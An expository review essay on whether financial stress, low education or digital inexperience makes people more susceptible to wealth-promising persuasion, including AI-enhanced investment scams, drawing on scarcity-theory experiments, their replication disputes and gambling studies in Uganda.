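# Promises of wealth, financial stress and AI persuasion: who is more susceptible, and how to measure it

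## The question and the terms it needs

Many advertisements and frauds offer a way out of money trouble, such as a jackpot, a side income or a supposedly guaranteed investment. Economists have studied the appeal of such offers to poor households, regulators have studied the fraud, and computer scientists have more recently begun to study persuasion by language models. These fields have no shared name for the subject. *Aspiration-targeted persuasion*, a descriptive label rather than an established technical term, means persuasion that offers a route to wealth, income or status. The question is whether people who are short of money, or new to digital services, respond to it more than others, and whether AI content fitted to the individual widens the difference.

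Suppose Ann and Ben see the same AI-written advert on their phones. It promises a "guaranteed" $300 a week from a trading program in return for a $400 deposit. Ann has $6,000 in savings, enough for three months of expenses. Ben has no savings, and his rent is due. Both pay the deposit. The program doesn't exist, so they lose their money, which leaves Ann angry and Ben behind on his rent.

Ann and Ben behaved identically in the story and differed only in the harm they suffered, so the story doesn't show that Ben was easier to persuade. *Exposure* is how often a person meets a given appeal. *Susceptibility* is how much the appeal changes what the person believes or does, compared with not meeting it. If the same advert changes Ben's beliefs or behaviour more than Ann's, that is *differential susceptibility*. If Ben ends up worse off than Ann for any reason, that is *differential harm*, which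 also depends on exposure, the sum lost, how much of it is recovered and what savings remain.

The advert's wording matters too. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into a rational kind, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and *manipulation*, which bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Their list of manipulative strategies includes "unsubstantiated guarantees and illusions of reward", which describes Ann and Ben's advert well. They treat *exploitation*, taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances, as a separate form of influence. An honest offer of an expensive loan, timed for the week before payday, might be exploitation without being manipulation. In their account, *personalisation*, fitting a message to facts or inferences about its recipient, does little harm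 by itself but can make a manipulative message more effective.

Manipulation can wrong people even if they lose no money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls this process harm and holds that every manipulative attempt causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what someone believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. Most of the evidence on fraud concerns financial loss, which is an outcome harm.

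### Five ways of being badly placed

*Financial stress* means having too little money to meet needs or absorb a small shock, whether researchers measure it by bank balances or by people's own view of their finances. The term covers several conditions, and studies often measure one and draw conclusions about another. Low education and digital inexperience often accompany these conditions. The table gives a plausible mechanism for each, and a remedy that would fit if the mechanism were real.

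| Condition | Why the advert might work | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Low income over years | Few other routes to a large sum | Better pay; access to saving and fair credit |
| Temporary cash shortage | A bill due this week makes fast money urgent | Emergency cash; a delay before payment goes through |
| Feeling poor | A wish to catch up with others | Realistic information about returns; extra cash may do little |
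| Low education | Harder to check a promised return against what markets pay | Teaching; plainer disclosure |
| Digital inexperience | Harder to recognise a fake site, profile or payment page | Practice; safer default settings |

Feeling poor is often a sense of being worse off than comparable people, called *relative deprivation*, which even someone on a good salary can have. A *first-time digital user* is someone with little experience of smartphones, online services or digital payments, and may be a prosperous farmer or a retired headteacher.

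In American data, these conditions overlap only partly. According to the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, 21 percent of adults with family incomes under $25,000 had set aside three months of expenses in 2025. The figure was 75 percent for those with incomes of $100,000 or more, so a quarter of the highest-income group had no such fund. How people feel about their finances also matches their savings only loosely. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that 73 percent of adults said they were at least doing okay financially, while 63 percent would cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent. So at least one adult in ten felt okay but would have had to, or chosen to, borrow, sell something or go without.

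Fraud surveys suggest that the distinctions matter. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. People with household incomes of $50,000 or less were more likely to have lost money. Among those who lost money, 38 percent said they probably or certainly could not find $2,000 within a month, compared with 20 percent of those who did not. Education made little or no difference. Because the survey came after the scam, DeLiema and colleagues note that the scam itself may have left some people short of cash.

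Digital skill may be another separate matter. In *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (2026), people who were more confident that they could tell AI-made content from human content scored as less vulnerable, while years spent abroad and money sent home did not predict vulnerability. This only suggests a role for skill, because being confident in a skill is not quite the same as having it.

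### From advert to loss

A short chain of factors connects an advert to a loss:

expected loss = chance of exposure × chance of complying × amount lost × share not recovered

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. The chance of complying is calculated among people who have encountered the offer, and the amount lost is the average among those who complied. The last factor must be a share of dollars rather than victims, because otherwise a few large refunds will distort it.

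Suppose that over a year Ann and Ben each have an even chance of seeing the advert, that 4 percent of people who see it pay $400, and that 90 percent of the money is never recovered. The expected loss for each of them is 0.5 × 0.04 × $400 × 0.9, or $7.20. If Ann pays, she loses $360, which is 6 percent of her $6,000 in savings. For someone with $600 in savings, the same loss would be 60 percent. Ben has no savings, so the sensible measure for him is which bill goes unpaid. The World Bank's *Building disaster resilience among the vulnerable* applies the same reasoning to floods and storms, with an indicator based on the premise that a dollar of lost assets means different things to a well-off person and a poor one.

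So the poorer person can suffer more even when both people are equally susceptible. Other links can widen the gap or reverse it. If Ben were certain to see the advert, his expected loss would double to $14.40. If the fraudster talked Ann into depositing $5,000, her expected loss would rise to $90, and losing the deposit would take three quarters of her savings.

Complying involves more than one step, and a condition that makes people reply to a message does not necessarily make them pay. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey, 47 percent of people never engaged with the scammer, 30 percent engaged but kept their money, and 23 percent paid. The proportions varied greatly by type of scam. With fake job offers, 81 percent engaged and 25 percent lost money; with bogus tax demands, 15 percent engaged and 3 percent lost money.

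### Whether AI widens the gap

To say that AI makes things worse for people under financial stress in particular, one needs four groups and a subtraction:

differential susceptibility = (stressed with AI − stressed without AI) − (secure with AI − secure without AI)

Say that 12 in 100 financially stressed people pay when they see the AI-made advert, and 8 in 100 pay when they see an ordinary version. The first bracket is the difference AI makes to them, 4 points. Among secure people the figures are 7 and 5, so the second bracket is 2 points. The result is 2 points of extra effect on the stressed group. The stressed group also paid more often without AI, 8 against 5, but that gap existed already and the subtraction removes it. (As ratios the two effects look nearly alike, 1.5 and 1.4, so the choice of scale matters.)

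"Without AI" can mean two things. If the comparison group sees no advert, the formula measures how much more the whole appeal moves stressed people. If the comparison group sees an advert that a person wrote, or one that ignores who the reader is, the formula measures what the AI or the personalisation adds. A study can find a large difference with one comparison and none with the other. Experimenters can randomly assign who sees which advert but can seldom assign who is poor, so a positive result shows that AI moves the stressed group more, but not that stress is the reason.

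Epidemiologists have worked on the same problem for decades. *Differential vulnerability and susceptibility* (Diderichsen, Hallqvist and Whitehead, 2018) notes that in many countries deaths from alcohol are more common among the disadvantaged, even though heavy drinking is more common among the better off. In a Danish study it cites, heavy drinking added 577 cases of alcohol-related disease per 100,000 person-years among well-educated men and 866 among men with little schooling. The difference in effects is 289 cases per 100,000 person-years.

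They also show why nobody can divide a gap between groups neatly into a part due to exposure and a part due to susceptibility. In their invented example, heart disease strikes 500 in 100,000 rich people and 1,000 in 100,000 poor people. Smoking triples the risk in both groups, but 8 percent of the rich smoke and 20 percent of the poor. Equal smoking rates would reduce the gap by 171 cases. Giving smoking the same absolute effect in both groups would reduce it by 113. Doing both would reduce it by 217, well below the sum of the two, because some of the excess arises only when the poor both smoke more and are harmed more by smoking. The loss chain multiplies its factors in the same way, so there will be a similar overlap for a group that receives more offers and also yields to them more easily.

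### AI as the seller and AI as the product

AI can play two roles in Ann and Ben's story. It can make or deliver the appeal, by writing the advert, faking a celebrity's voice or keeping up the conversation that follows. It can also be the thing promised, a program that supposedly earns the money. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), a report for Ontario's securities regulator, distinguishes using generative AI to "turbocharge" existing scams from selling "AI-enhanced" opportunities.

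*OSC research finds AI-enhanced scams pose significant risk to investors*, an announcement by the regulator, the Ontario Securities Commission, reports an experiment on AI as the maker. Participants in an online simulation put 22 percent more into AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones. This result compares investment with and without AI for all participants pooled together, so it gives the size of one bracket in the formula but doesn't show whether the bracket is larger for people like Ben.

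The CFTC, the American regulator of futures and other derivatives, describes a fraud in which AI was the product. Mirror Trading International let customers join for $100 in bitcoin, with "no trading experience required", and promised guaranteed returns from a trading bot. Its operator stole more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people. The entry price was low enough for people with very little money, but the average loss, roughly $74,000 on those figures, suggests that much of the money came from people who had more, or who borrowed.

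The two roles need separate evidence because they call for different defences. A tool that detects fake video doesn't help against a truthful-looking advert for a worthless bot. Official totals can blur the two roles, because a complaint that mentions AI could concern either. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI tied $632 million, or about 7 percent, of the $8.6 billion in investment-scam losses for 2025 to AI, and said its AI figures might be too low.

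### Four accounts of who is at risk

One view is that money worries weaken judgment. On this view, Ben reads the small print less carefully because he is preoccupied with his unpaid rent, and after payday he would scroll past the offer. If so, a pause before payment, or help that arrives before the bill, should protect him. Experiments on scarcity have tested this idea, but their results are disputed.

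But Ben may be thinking clearly. If no wage or bank loan will ever bring him a lump sum, a small chance of one may be worth more to him than to Ann, who can wait and save. He may even have doubts and go ahead. The title of a study of people's emotions during financial scams, *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026), describes that state of mind. Consistent with this, DeLiema and colleagues found that among people who engaged with a scammer, those who lost money agreed more strongly that they had seen a chance to get ahead financially. Ben's reasoning can be sound even though his premise is false, because a trading program that does not exist has no chance of paying, unlike a lottery ticket. A pause would do little for him, since he needs true information about the offer or another way to raise the money.

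A third account attributes the difference to Ben's circumstances rather than his thinking. Poorer people may meet more bad offers and have less protection afterwards, with no adviser to call and no bank that readily refunds them. In the study of Sub-Saharan African migrants, earlier exposure to scams was the strongest predictor of vulnerability, and people whom scammers had targeted once were more likely to be targeted again. If this account is right, harm would be unequal even where the result of the formula above is zero, and rules on advertising and refunds would do more good than lessons in spotting fraud.

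The opposing view is that richer people are better targets. A fraudster who must spend weeks on each victim has good reason to choose people with savings. Deliema, Shadel and colleagues (2020), in *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud*, cite earlier research in which victims of investment fraud had higher socioeconomic status than the general American population. *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud* points to times when people have a large sum to invest, such as after a house sale or an inheritance. Canadian evidence supports this view less clearly. The victims in *The demographic profile of victims of investment fraud* were not particularly rich, and many had borrowed to invest. The Government of Canada's *Who is vulnerable to fraud* rates graduates earning over $100,000 as vulnerable to fraud as people who did not finish high school and earn under $30,000.

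Profiles of victims cannot settle the question, because they combine the effects of every link in the chain. People with nothing to invest rarely appear among the victims of investment fraud, however easily an advert might sway them. Fraudsters could also have less reason to prefer the rich if language models make each conversation almost free, since people with little money would then be worth targeting. Both accounts could also be true, because people like Ann could lose more dollars while people like Ben lose a larger share of their wealth.

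Calling poor people "vulnerable" can also be condescending, because it can imply that having little money is a mental failing. The word once had a similar meaning. Diderichsen and colleagues note that early international guidelines on medical research used "vulnerability" to mean a lack of individual autonomy. Many people already judge fraud victims harshly. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey, 43 percent of those who had not engaged with a scammer thought fraud victims were gullible, as did 36 percent of those who had lost money. The practical danger is that a bank or an app that treats low income as a sign of poor judgment could refuse Ben a sound investment or a fair loan and describe the refusal as protection.

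Diderichsen and colleagues use "vulnerability" to mean the combination of exposure, susceptibility and the capacity to respond, so it describes someone's situation as much as the person. The objection also applies to remedies. Ben needs *discernment*, the ability to tell bad offers from good ones, not distrust of all of them. A warning that frightened him away from every message about money would protect him from the fake trading program, but it might also make him miss a real job.

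## Does lack of money impair judgment? The farmer study and its replications

One explanation for Ben's payment was that worry about the rent made him read the small print less carefully. The idea comes from scarcity theory, which the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir set out in their 2013 book *Scarcity*. They define scarcity as having less than you feel you need, so a well-paid person with large debts can experience it too. They argue that a shortage uses up mental capacity, because people keep thinking about it while doing other things, and that it narrows their attention to whatever is missing.

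Narrowed attention can help as well as harm. *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance* (De Almeida, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a restaurant menu. People on a low budget looked at the prices more than people on a high budget did, but paid less attention to a notice about a discount that would have been especially useful to them. Other studies cited in the paper found that people short of money weigh trade-offs more carefully and are more likely to notice hidden taxes.

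The theory predicts that Ben will think less clearly in the week before payday than in the week after. Because this compares the same person at two times, it is easier to test than most claims about poverty. Researchers can change the day the money arrives, but they can't make someone poor for ten years.

### Shoppers and sugarcane farmers

*Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) reported the best-known evidence. The researchers first asked 101 shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine that their car needed a repair and to think about how they would pay. The repair cost $150 for some and $1,500 for others. While they thought about it, the shoppers took two tests. One was Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a pattern has a piece missing. The other measured cognitive control, the ability to override a first impulse, by asking them to press a key on the same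 side as some pictures and on the opposite side from others.

The researchers then split the shoppers at the median income, adjusted for household size. With the $150 repair, the richer and poorer halves scored about the same. With the $1,500 repair, the poorer half did much worse on both tests, while the richer half did as well as before. The effect was around 0.9 standard deviations, or roughly 13 points on an IQ scale. Mani and colleagues compared it to losing a night's sleep. "Poor" is relative here, since the median household income in the sample was about $70,000 and the lowest about $20,000.

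Three more experiments tested other explanations. Paying 25 cents for each correct answer didn't help the poorer half, who earned 18 percent less than the richer half. Letting people answer the car question before the tests made no difference either. When the researchers used the same numbers in problems unrelated to money, the gap between the two halves no longer depended on how large the numbers were, so fear of large numbers didn't seem to be the cause.

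To study real rather than imagined money problems, the team also tested 464 small sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India. They receive most of their income once a year, after the harvest, and run short before it. In the 15 days before the pre-harvest interview, 78 percent had pawned something and 99 percent had loans, compared with 4 percent and 13 percent after the harvest. The same farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of 10 matrix puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. They also took a counting version of the Stroop test, in which the right answer to "5 5 5" is "three". Their time for the whole test fell from 146 seconds before the harvest to 131 after it, and their errors fell from 5.93 to 5.16.

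Many things change around a harvest besides money. The season changes, but sugar mills spread the harvest over several months, so the same month fell before the harvest for some farmers and after it for others. Workload and anxiety about the crop also change, but 316 of the farmers had already cut their cane at the first interview and were only waiting for the mill to pay. Their scores improved by almost the same amount once the money came. In an earlier pilot with 188 farmers, spending on food hardly changed around the harvest, which counts against hunger as the explanation.

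Practice could also explain why the farmers did better after the harvest, since they were taking the tests for the second time. To check this, Mani and colleagues had kept back 100 farmers and tested them only after the harvest. These farmers did about as well on the puzzles, and were about as fast on the counting test, as those who had taken both tests before. But there was some sign that practice reduced counting errors.

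### The dispute over the 2013 results

Three months later the same journal published *Comment on "Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function"* (Wicherts and Zand Scholten, 2013), which objected to the way the mall experiments divided people into rich and poor at the median income. This treats someone just below the median the same as the poorest person in the sample. When Wicherts and Zand Scholten used actual incomes instead, the expensive repair did not hurt poorer shoppers' puzzle scores significantly more than richer shoppers' in any of the three experiments about money (p = 0.08, 0.32 and 0.16). The estimated effect was about as large in the experiment that had nothing to do with money, although that one had only 39 participants.

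Their second complaint was that the cognitive control test was too easy. More than half of the richer shoppers got 11 or 12 items right out of 12. If worry had slightly lowered their performance, the test might not have detected it, because they had little or no room to score higher without the worry. Wicherts and Zand Scholten also found it suspicious that practice had almost no effect on the farmers' scores, since people usually do better on such tests the second time, especially if they have had little schooling.

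In *Response to Comment on "Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function"* (2013), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues replied that the income effect remained reliable across their experiments when they used actual incomes, and that neither easy tests nor practice explained their results. Both sides can be right about incomes, because three results that each fall short of significance can be significant when combined. Combining the critics' three p-values by a standard method (Stouffer's) gives about 0.02, which is some evidence of an effect but little support for one as large as 13 IQ points.

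O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 published scarcity experiments online, using methods fixed in advance and 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. Only four produced a significant result, and in six the effect ran in the opposite direction. Collins (2022) points out in *Replicating scarcity* that the fourth mall experiment was one of those that failed to replicate.

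*A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023), a letter in the same journal, disputes that the audit represents the field fairly. O'Donnell and colleagues themselves say that their method cannot test studies like the one with the farmers, because nobody can repeat a harvest online. The audit therefore casts doubt mainly on experiments in which people imagine being short of money.

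### When real money arrives

Later harvest studies had mixed results. In *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance*, Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025) report that researchers in Zambia and Uganda found the same pattern as in India, with effects that ranged from small to huge. The largest, from Uganda, was 3.76 standard deviations. An effect that large would mean that the average farmer after the harvest outscored more than 99.9 percent of farmers before it. Szecsi and colleagues called the effect unrealistic and left the study out of their main analysis.

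They count a study of Brazilian farmers as a failure to replicate. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues describe the same research differently in *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday* (2020). They say low income did impair thinking in the poorest municipalities, while uncertainty about income, caused by the risk of drought, impaired it among farmers at many income levels. One of them co-wrote the Brazilian study, so they know it well but are hardly neutral. If they are right about uncertainty, Ben might be distracted more by not knowing whether he will have enough money than by how little he has.

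Paydays allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can randomly assign people to be tested before or after the money comes. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, did this with 3,821 Americans whose household incomes were below $40,000. People in the before-payday group typically had about a third less in the bank than those in the after-payday group, and had spent 20 to 33 percent less in the previous week. But the two groups did equally well on tests of attention, memory and reasoning, including a version of the farmers' counting test.

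In their 2020 article, Mani and colleagues argued that this study had tested people too far from payday. For someone paid every two weeks, seven days before one payday is also seven days after the last. They reanalyzed data from the larger of its two surveys and found that people who finished the survey no more than about three days before payday scored 4.8 percent lower on the counting test than people who took it after payday.

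This is suggestive at most. Participants chose when to answer, so those who waited until just before payday may have differed from the others to begin with, as Mani and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that the result changes with the measure, for example when it is speed instead of correct answers. Half of the people assigned to answer before payday did so more than six days ahead, so the finding rests on a minority of them. Another team reanalysed the same study and, according to Szecsi and colleagues, found an effect in people under 30 or over 70 with incomes below $750. That team used one survey to form the hypothesis and the other to test it, which makes a chance finding less likely.

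The best evidence that lack of cash affects attention comes from *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2024), a study of 408 low-income men hired to make disposable leaf plates for two weeks in rural Odisha, India. It was the lean season, when farm work is scarce, and about two thirds of the men said they would struggle to find 1,000 rupees, or four days' wages, in an emergency. All of them earned a fixed amount per plate, but some received everything on the last day, while others received what they had earned so far four days before the end. The early payment added nothing to the men's pay and only gave some of them cash sooner.

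The men who got their money early used it to pay off loans and buy food, soap and fuel. From the next day they made 6.9 percent more plates than the others. The gain was concentrated among the poorer workers. The researchers measured attention by examining the plates, because a careless worker uses more leaves and stitches and makes holes when he pulls out a mistake. Signs of carelessness fell by 0.08 standard deviations overall, a result that could easily be chance (p = 0.09), and by 0.13 among the poorer workers (p = 0.04).

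Kaur and colleagues present evidence against several other explanations. Announcing the pay schedule changed nothing, so the men weren't simply grateful for better terms. Output rose overnight, too soon for better nutrition to explain it. In a separate test, a higher rate per plate made the men work faster but not more carefully, which suggests that the drop in mistakes came from something other than effort. Szecsi and colleagues raise another explanation, which remains open. The men who were paid early were also better off than the coworkers sitting next to them, and that may have lifted their spirits. If so, the effect came from relative deprivation, and having more cash might not help if everyone else had more too.

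The studies of Indian workers and American survey participants may have produced different results because payday mattered more to the workers. Kaur and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also point to differences in how poor the two groups were and in what the researchers measured.

A simpler approach is to give people money. Szecsi and colleagues report that cash transfers in Liberia, the United States and Canada did not consistently improve performance on mental tests, and that any effect found was about 0.12 standard deviations. Debt relief may do more. De Almeida and colleagues cite a study in which poor people did better on tests after debt relief, and the number of debts cleared seemed particularly important. That fits the idea of preoccupation, because each debt is one more thing to keep track of.

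### Adding up the evidence

Szecsi and colleagues combined 26 results from 14 experiments and natural experiments with real money, covering 30,341 participants. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. The combined estimate was 0.06 in favour of having more money, or about one point on an IQ scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.18.

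They also calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. Theirs was 1.35, and they treat anything between one third and three as inconclusive. The figures differ with the way in which people's money changed:

| What researchers compared | Results pooled | *g* (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after harvest | 9 | −0.03 (−0.48 to 0.39) | 0.95 |
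| Before and after payday | 5 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.05) | 0.18 |
| With and without a cash transfer | 13 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.13) | 8.08 |

The payday data are about five times more probable if there is no effect than if there is one. The cash-transfer data are about eight times more probable if there is an effect. Neither figure is very stable. When Szecsi and colleagues repeated the cash-transfer analysis in 12 reasonable ways, three versions supported an effect, two supported no effect and seven were inconclusive. The harvest row includes the implausible Ugandan results because there would otherwise have been too few studies to analyse. Its interval is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it.

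The effect may also depend on the type of test. Memory seemed unaffected by money. The estimate was highest, at 0.11, for executive functions, which include the ability to ignore distractions and suppress a first impulse. If any mental abilities protect people from a countdown timer and a promise of easy income, it is probably these, but the evidence that money affects them was still inconclusive.

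All these studies concern fairly small changes in what people have. A man who receives a week's wages early is still poor, so a near-zero result around payday doesn't show that years of poverty have no effect on thinking. De Almeida and colleagues pooled 256 results covering 111,852 people, many from studies that simply compared people who had been poor, as children or as adults, with people who had not. The poorer groups scored 0.43 standard deviations lower. Accounting for education reduced the gap to 0.15. The researchers put the reduction at 60 percent, though the rounded figures give slightly more.

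Poverty may impair judgment partly through education, since poor children often go to worse schools and leave them earlier. If so, adjusting for education hides part of poverty's effect. Causation can also run the other way, since people who find learning hard may earn less.

### From attention to persuasion

No participant in the mall, cane field or plate workshop studies had to decide whether to believe an advert. The results apply to Ben's deposit only if people who do worse on puzzles or make more mistakes at work are also easier to persuade. That may be true, but these studies didn't test it.

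Even if money worries do impair judgment, the number of extra victims depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose that 10 in 100 people would pay for the fake trading program, and that money worries lower their resistance to it by as many standard deviations as they lower test scores. An effect as large as the one in the mall would raise the number to 35. Szecsi and colleagues' estimate of 0.06 standard deviations would raise it to 11, and the top of their interval would raise it to 13 or 14. On current evidence, money worries might add a few victims by clouding judgment, but they are unlikely to triple the number.

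Scarcity theory also doesn't settle whether being short of money would make Ben more or less susceptible to the advert. The advert is about money, which is what scarcity is supposed to make him focus on. He might fix on the $300 a week and fail to notice that the company has no licence or address. Or he might compare the $400 deposit with his rent and close the page. The studies of trade-offs and hidden taxes point to the second outcome, at least when the advert states the deposit. A fraudster who mentions the deposit only after a week of friendly messages would delay that comparison until Ben was already hoping for the income.

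Studies of financial choices address the question more directly than puzzles do. In Carvalho and colleagues' experiment, participants divided $500 between an earlier cheque and a later one that earned interest. When the earlier cheque was available the same day instead of four weeks later, people waiting for payday shifted about $10 more towards it than people who had just been paid. They showed no such impatience when choosing between a short survey soon and a longer one later, where money was not at stake. Carvalho and colleagues think the people waiting for payday were just short of cash. A person with an overdue bill can value $100 today very highly without thinking any less clearly, which supports the view that Ben may know what he is doing.

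The same participants chose among gambles ranging from a certain $28 to an even chance of about $70 or almost nothing. They were no more willing to take risks before payday than after it. Haushofer and Fehr (2014) reviewed wider evidence and concluded that the stress of poverty may make people more short-sighted but also more averse to risk. Someone in that state should dislike an openly speculative investment but might still accept a "guaranteed" weekly income, which promises quick money and conceals the risk. If so, the word "guaranteed" might do more to persuade Ben than the size of the return, and if feeling poor leads people to gamble, it must do so for another reason.

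O'Donnell and colleagues concluded that feeling poor may well influence financial decisions, even though it had little influence on mental ability in their set of studies. In three of the four experiments they successfully replicated, people first thought about a financial constraint and then made a financial or consumer decision. One of the original papers reported that a drop in income shortens people's time horizon, and another that people with limited money prefer lasting goods to experiences. An appeal could exploit such changes in preference as easily as reduced mental ability.

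A direct test would have to vary money and persuasion separately. Researchers could pay some workers a few days early, as Kaur and colleagues did, and then show each worker either a plain or a persuasive description of an offer. The offers would have to be mock-ups so that nobody lost money, but the workers would need to believe their choice was real. Some offers should be sound, so that the test measures whether workers can tell good offers from bad ones.

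Such a test should also measure what people remember about the offers, because recording only who said yes could not separate worry from need as the explanation. If worry is the problem, workers who have just been paid should recall more of the warning signs, such as the missing licence, and turn down more of the bad offers. If need is the problem, they should recall no more than workers awaiting pay but still be less interested in the offers.

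Researchers would need about 5,700 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 23,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 2-point extra effect in the earlier invented example at the usual 5 percent significance level. Carvalho and colleagues surveyed 3,821 people, and Kaur and colleagues hired 408.

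## Why poor households bet: evidence from Uganda and Brazil

If money worries impair judgment only slightly, they are probably not the main reason poor people make bets that lose money on average. Betting is easier to study than fraud because the prizes are real. Unlike Ben's trading program, a licensed bookmaker pays some of its customers, and people can know roughly what the odds are and still bet. The question is why they accept a *negative expected return*, meaning that the average ticket pays back less than it costs.

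Poorer people often bet a larger share of their income. *Gambling, Saving, and Lumpy Liquidity Needs* (Herskowitz, 2021) cites a survey of Kampala, Uganda, in which 37 percent of men aged 18 to 40 had bet in the past year. They staked 12 percent of their income on average, and the poorest fifth of men staked the largest share.

Some people surely bet for fun or because they are addicted. Economists and psychologists have proposed three other explanations, with different implications for what an advert could do. People may bet because it is their only way to pay for something large, because they feel poorer than others, or because they overestimate their chances of winning.

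### A ticket for a motorbike

Suppose a courier has 10 to spare, in any currency, and needs 100 for a motorbike. A bookmaker offers him a ticket for 10 with a 1-in-12 chance of paying 100. The ticket returns 8.33 on average, a loss of a sixth of the stake, so it would be a bad buy if he only wanted money for small purchases.

But a motorbike would let him deliver across the whole city. Say owning one is worth 150 to him, while 10 spent on small things is worth 10. The ticket is then worth 150 ÷ 12, or 12.5, more than the 10 he gives up. The bet makes sense whenever the motorbike is worth more than 120 to him. He can't buy a tenth of a motorbike, so his 10 does little for him unless it becomes 100. Economists call such a purchase indivisible, or "lumpy". Herskowitz traces this explanation of gambling to articles from 1948 and 1965.

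The courier could also save 10 a month and buy the motorbike in the tenth month. If he buys a ticket every month instead, he has only a 58 percent chance of winning at least once by then, so saving is better if the money is safe. But suppose that each month he has a 10 percent chance of losing all his savings to theft, a relative's illness or his own lack of self-control. His chance of reaching 100 in the tenth month is then 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, and the tickets are better. The two are about equal when the monthly risk is 6 percent. An affordable loan would be better than both, because he could buy the motorbike now and repay the loan from what he earned with it.

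Real tickets are usually worse than this one. Herskowitz estimates that a typical ticket in Kampala cost $0.35 and paid $55 if the bettor correctly predicted seven or eight football matches. It had about a 0.35 percent chance of winning and returned 55 percent of its price on average. At that return, the courier would have a 1 in 18 chance of winning 100, and the ticket would make sense only if the motorbike were worth more than about 180 to him. So the indivisible-purchase account can justify some bets that lose money on average, but only when the bettor strongly wants the purchase and has very poor alternatives.

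### Sports bettors in Kampala

Herskowitz tested the account in 2015 and 2016 with 1,708 men in Kampala who bet regularly. All were 18 to 40 years old, worked for themselves and earned less than $50 a week. The typical man earned about $29 a week and bet 8.5 percent of it. Interviewers visited 957 of the men five times over two months and the other 751 once.

The men had poor alternatives to betting. Fewer than half thought they could get a bank loan, and moneylenders typically charged 50 percent interest over six months. More than half feared theft at home. When interviewers asked how they might pay for a large purchase they wanted, almost all mentioned saving, but a quarter mentioned betting, about as many as mentioned any form of credit. Asked why they bet, 79 percent said for money and 15 percent for fun.

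People don't always know or admit why they gamble, so Herskowitz also looked at what the men did with their winnings. He divided them into better and worse savers, using an index that covers spare income, cash available, household size and access to a safe place for money. Winning a week's income raised the chance of making a single purchase worth at least that much by 7 percentage points among the worse savers, but made no detectable difference among the better savers. This fits the motorbike story, although winnings are not random, and Herskowitz could only adjust statistically for the kinds of bets each man placed.

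The main experiment changed the men's ability to save by giving some of them, chosen at random, a wooden savings box that they had to break open to get the money out. A month later, interviewers offered the men a choice between cash and betting tickets. The tickets were already filled in, so they offered mainly the chance of a payout and little of the fun of picking teams. Men with a box were about 14 percentage points less likely than men without one to take the maximum number of tickets. Their demand for betting was also 0.18 standard deviations lower on an index that combined these choices with the betting they reported.

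This evidence is encouraging but not strong. The men's own reports of how much they bet hardly changed. In the group that provides most of the ticket results, men who received a box had wanted slightly more tickets than the others at the start, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. A separate analysis that avoids this problem found an effect of about the same size, but with less certainty.

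The box's effect was concentrated among men who didn't already have something similar, as one would expect, but it was no larger for men who were worse at saving. Herskowitz points out that some of them had little money to put in a box, or had relatives who were asking for it.

A man who starts saving has less to spend on everything, including bets, so the box result alone doesn't show that he had been betting to raise a lump sum. A budgeting exercise gives clearer evidence. Interviewers took each man's earnings, subtracted what he spent on food, transport and rent, told him what was left and asked how much he could realistically save. A quarter of the men raised their earlier estimate. Those who did so just before the ticket offer were 44 percent less likely to take the maximum. If betting were only entertainment, men who discovered they had more spare money than they thought should have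 wanted more tickets. Nearly half lowered their estimates, which had no clear effect on their choices.

Another experiment came close to testing persuasion. Just before the ticket offer, interviewers reminded some of the men of a purchase they had said they wanted, and asked what it would cost, how much more money they needed and where they would buy it. The interviewers said nothing false and didn't mention betting. The share of men who took the maximum number of tickets rose from 42 to 49 percent. It rose by 11 percentage points among the worse savers and 2 among the better savers.

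This is differential susceptibility, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The 9-point gap between the two halves of the sample is borderline significant (p is about 0.05), and the evidence for a difference is stronger when Herskowitz uses the full index (p is about 0.02). All the men were also poor by most standards, so the experiment shows that a reminder works better on poor men who struggle to save than on poor men who manage to. A comparison with well-off people could come out differently.

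Even in Kampala, the need for a lump sum is only part of why men bet. Herskowitz found that the football calendar explained about 35 percent of the variation in how much the men bet, which suggests that enjoyment matters too. The other 65 percent can't all be attributed to need, because it also includes the effects of addiction, misjudgment and errors of memory.

### Feeling poorer than other people

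Psychologists who study relative deprivation think that feeling worse off than others can also lead people to gamble, unlike the courier in the example, who wants a motorbike whether or not his neighbour has one. In *Gambling as a Search for Justice*, Callan, Ellard and colleagues (2008) told some participants they had less discretionary income than similar people, and told others they had more. They then gave everyone $20 and an opportunity to gamble. Those told they had less were more likely to gamble.

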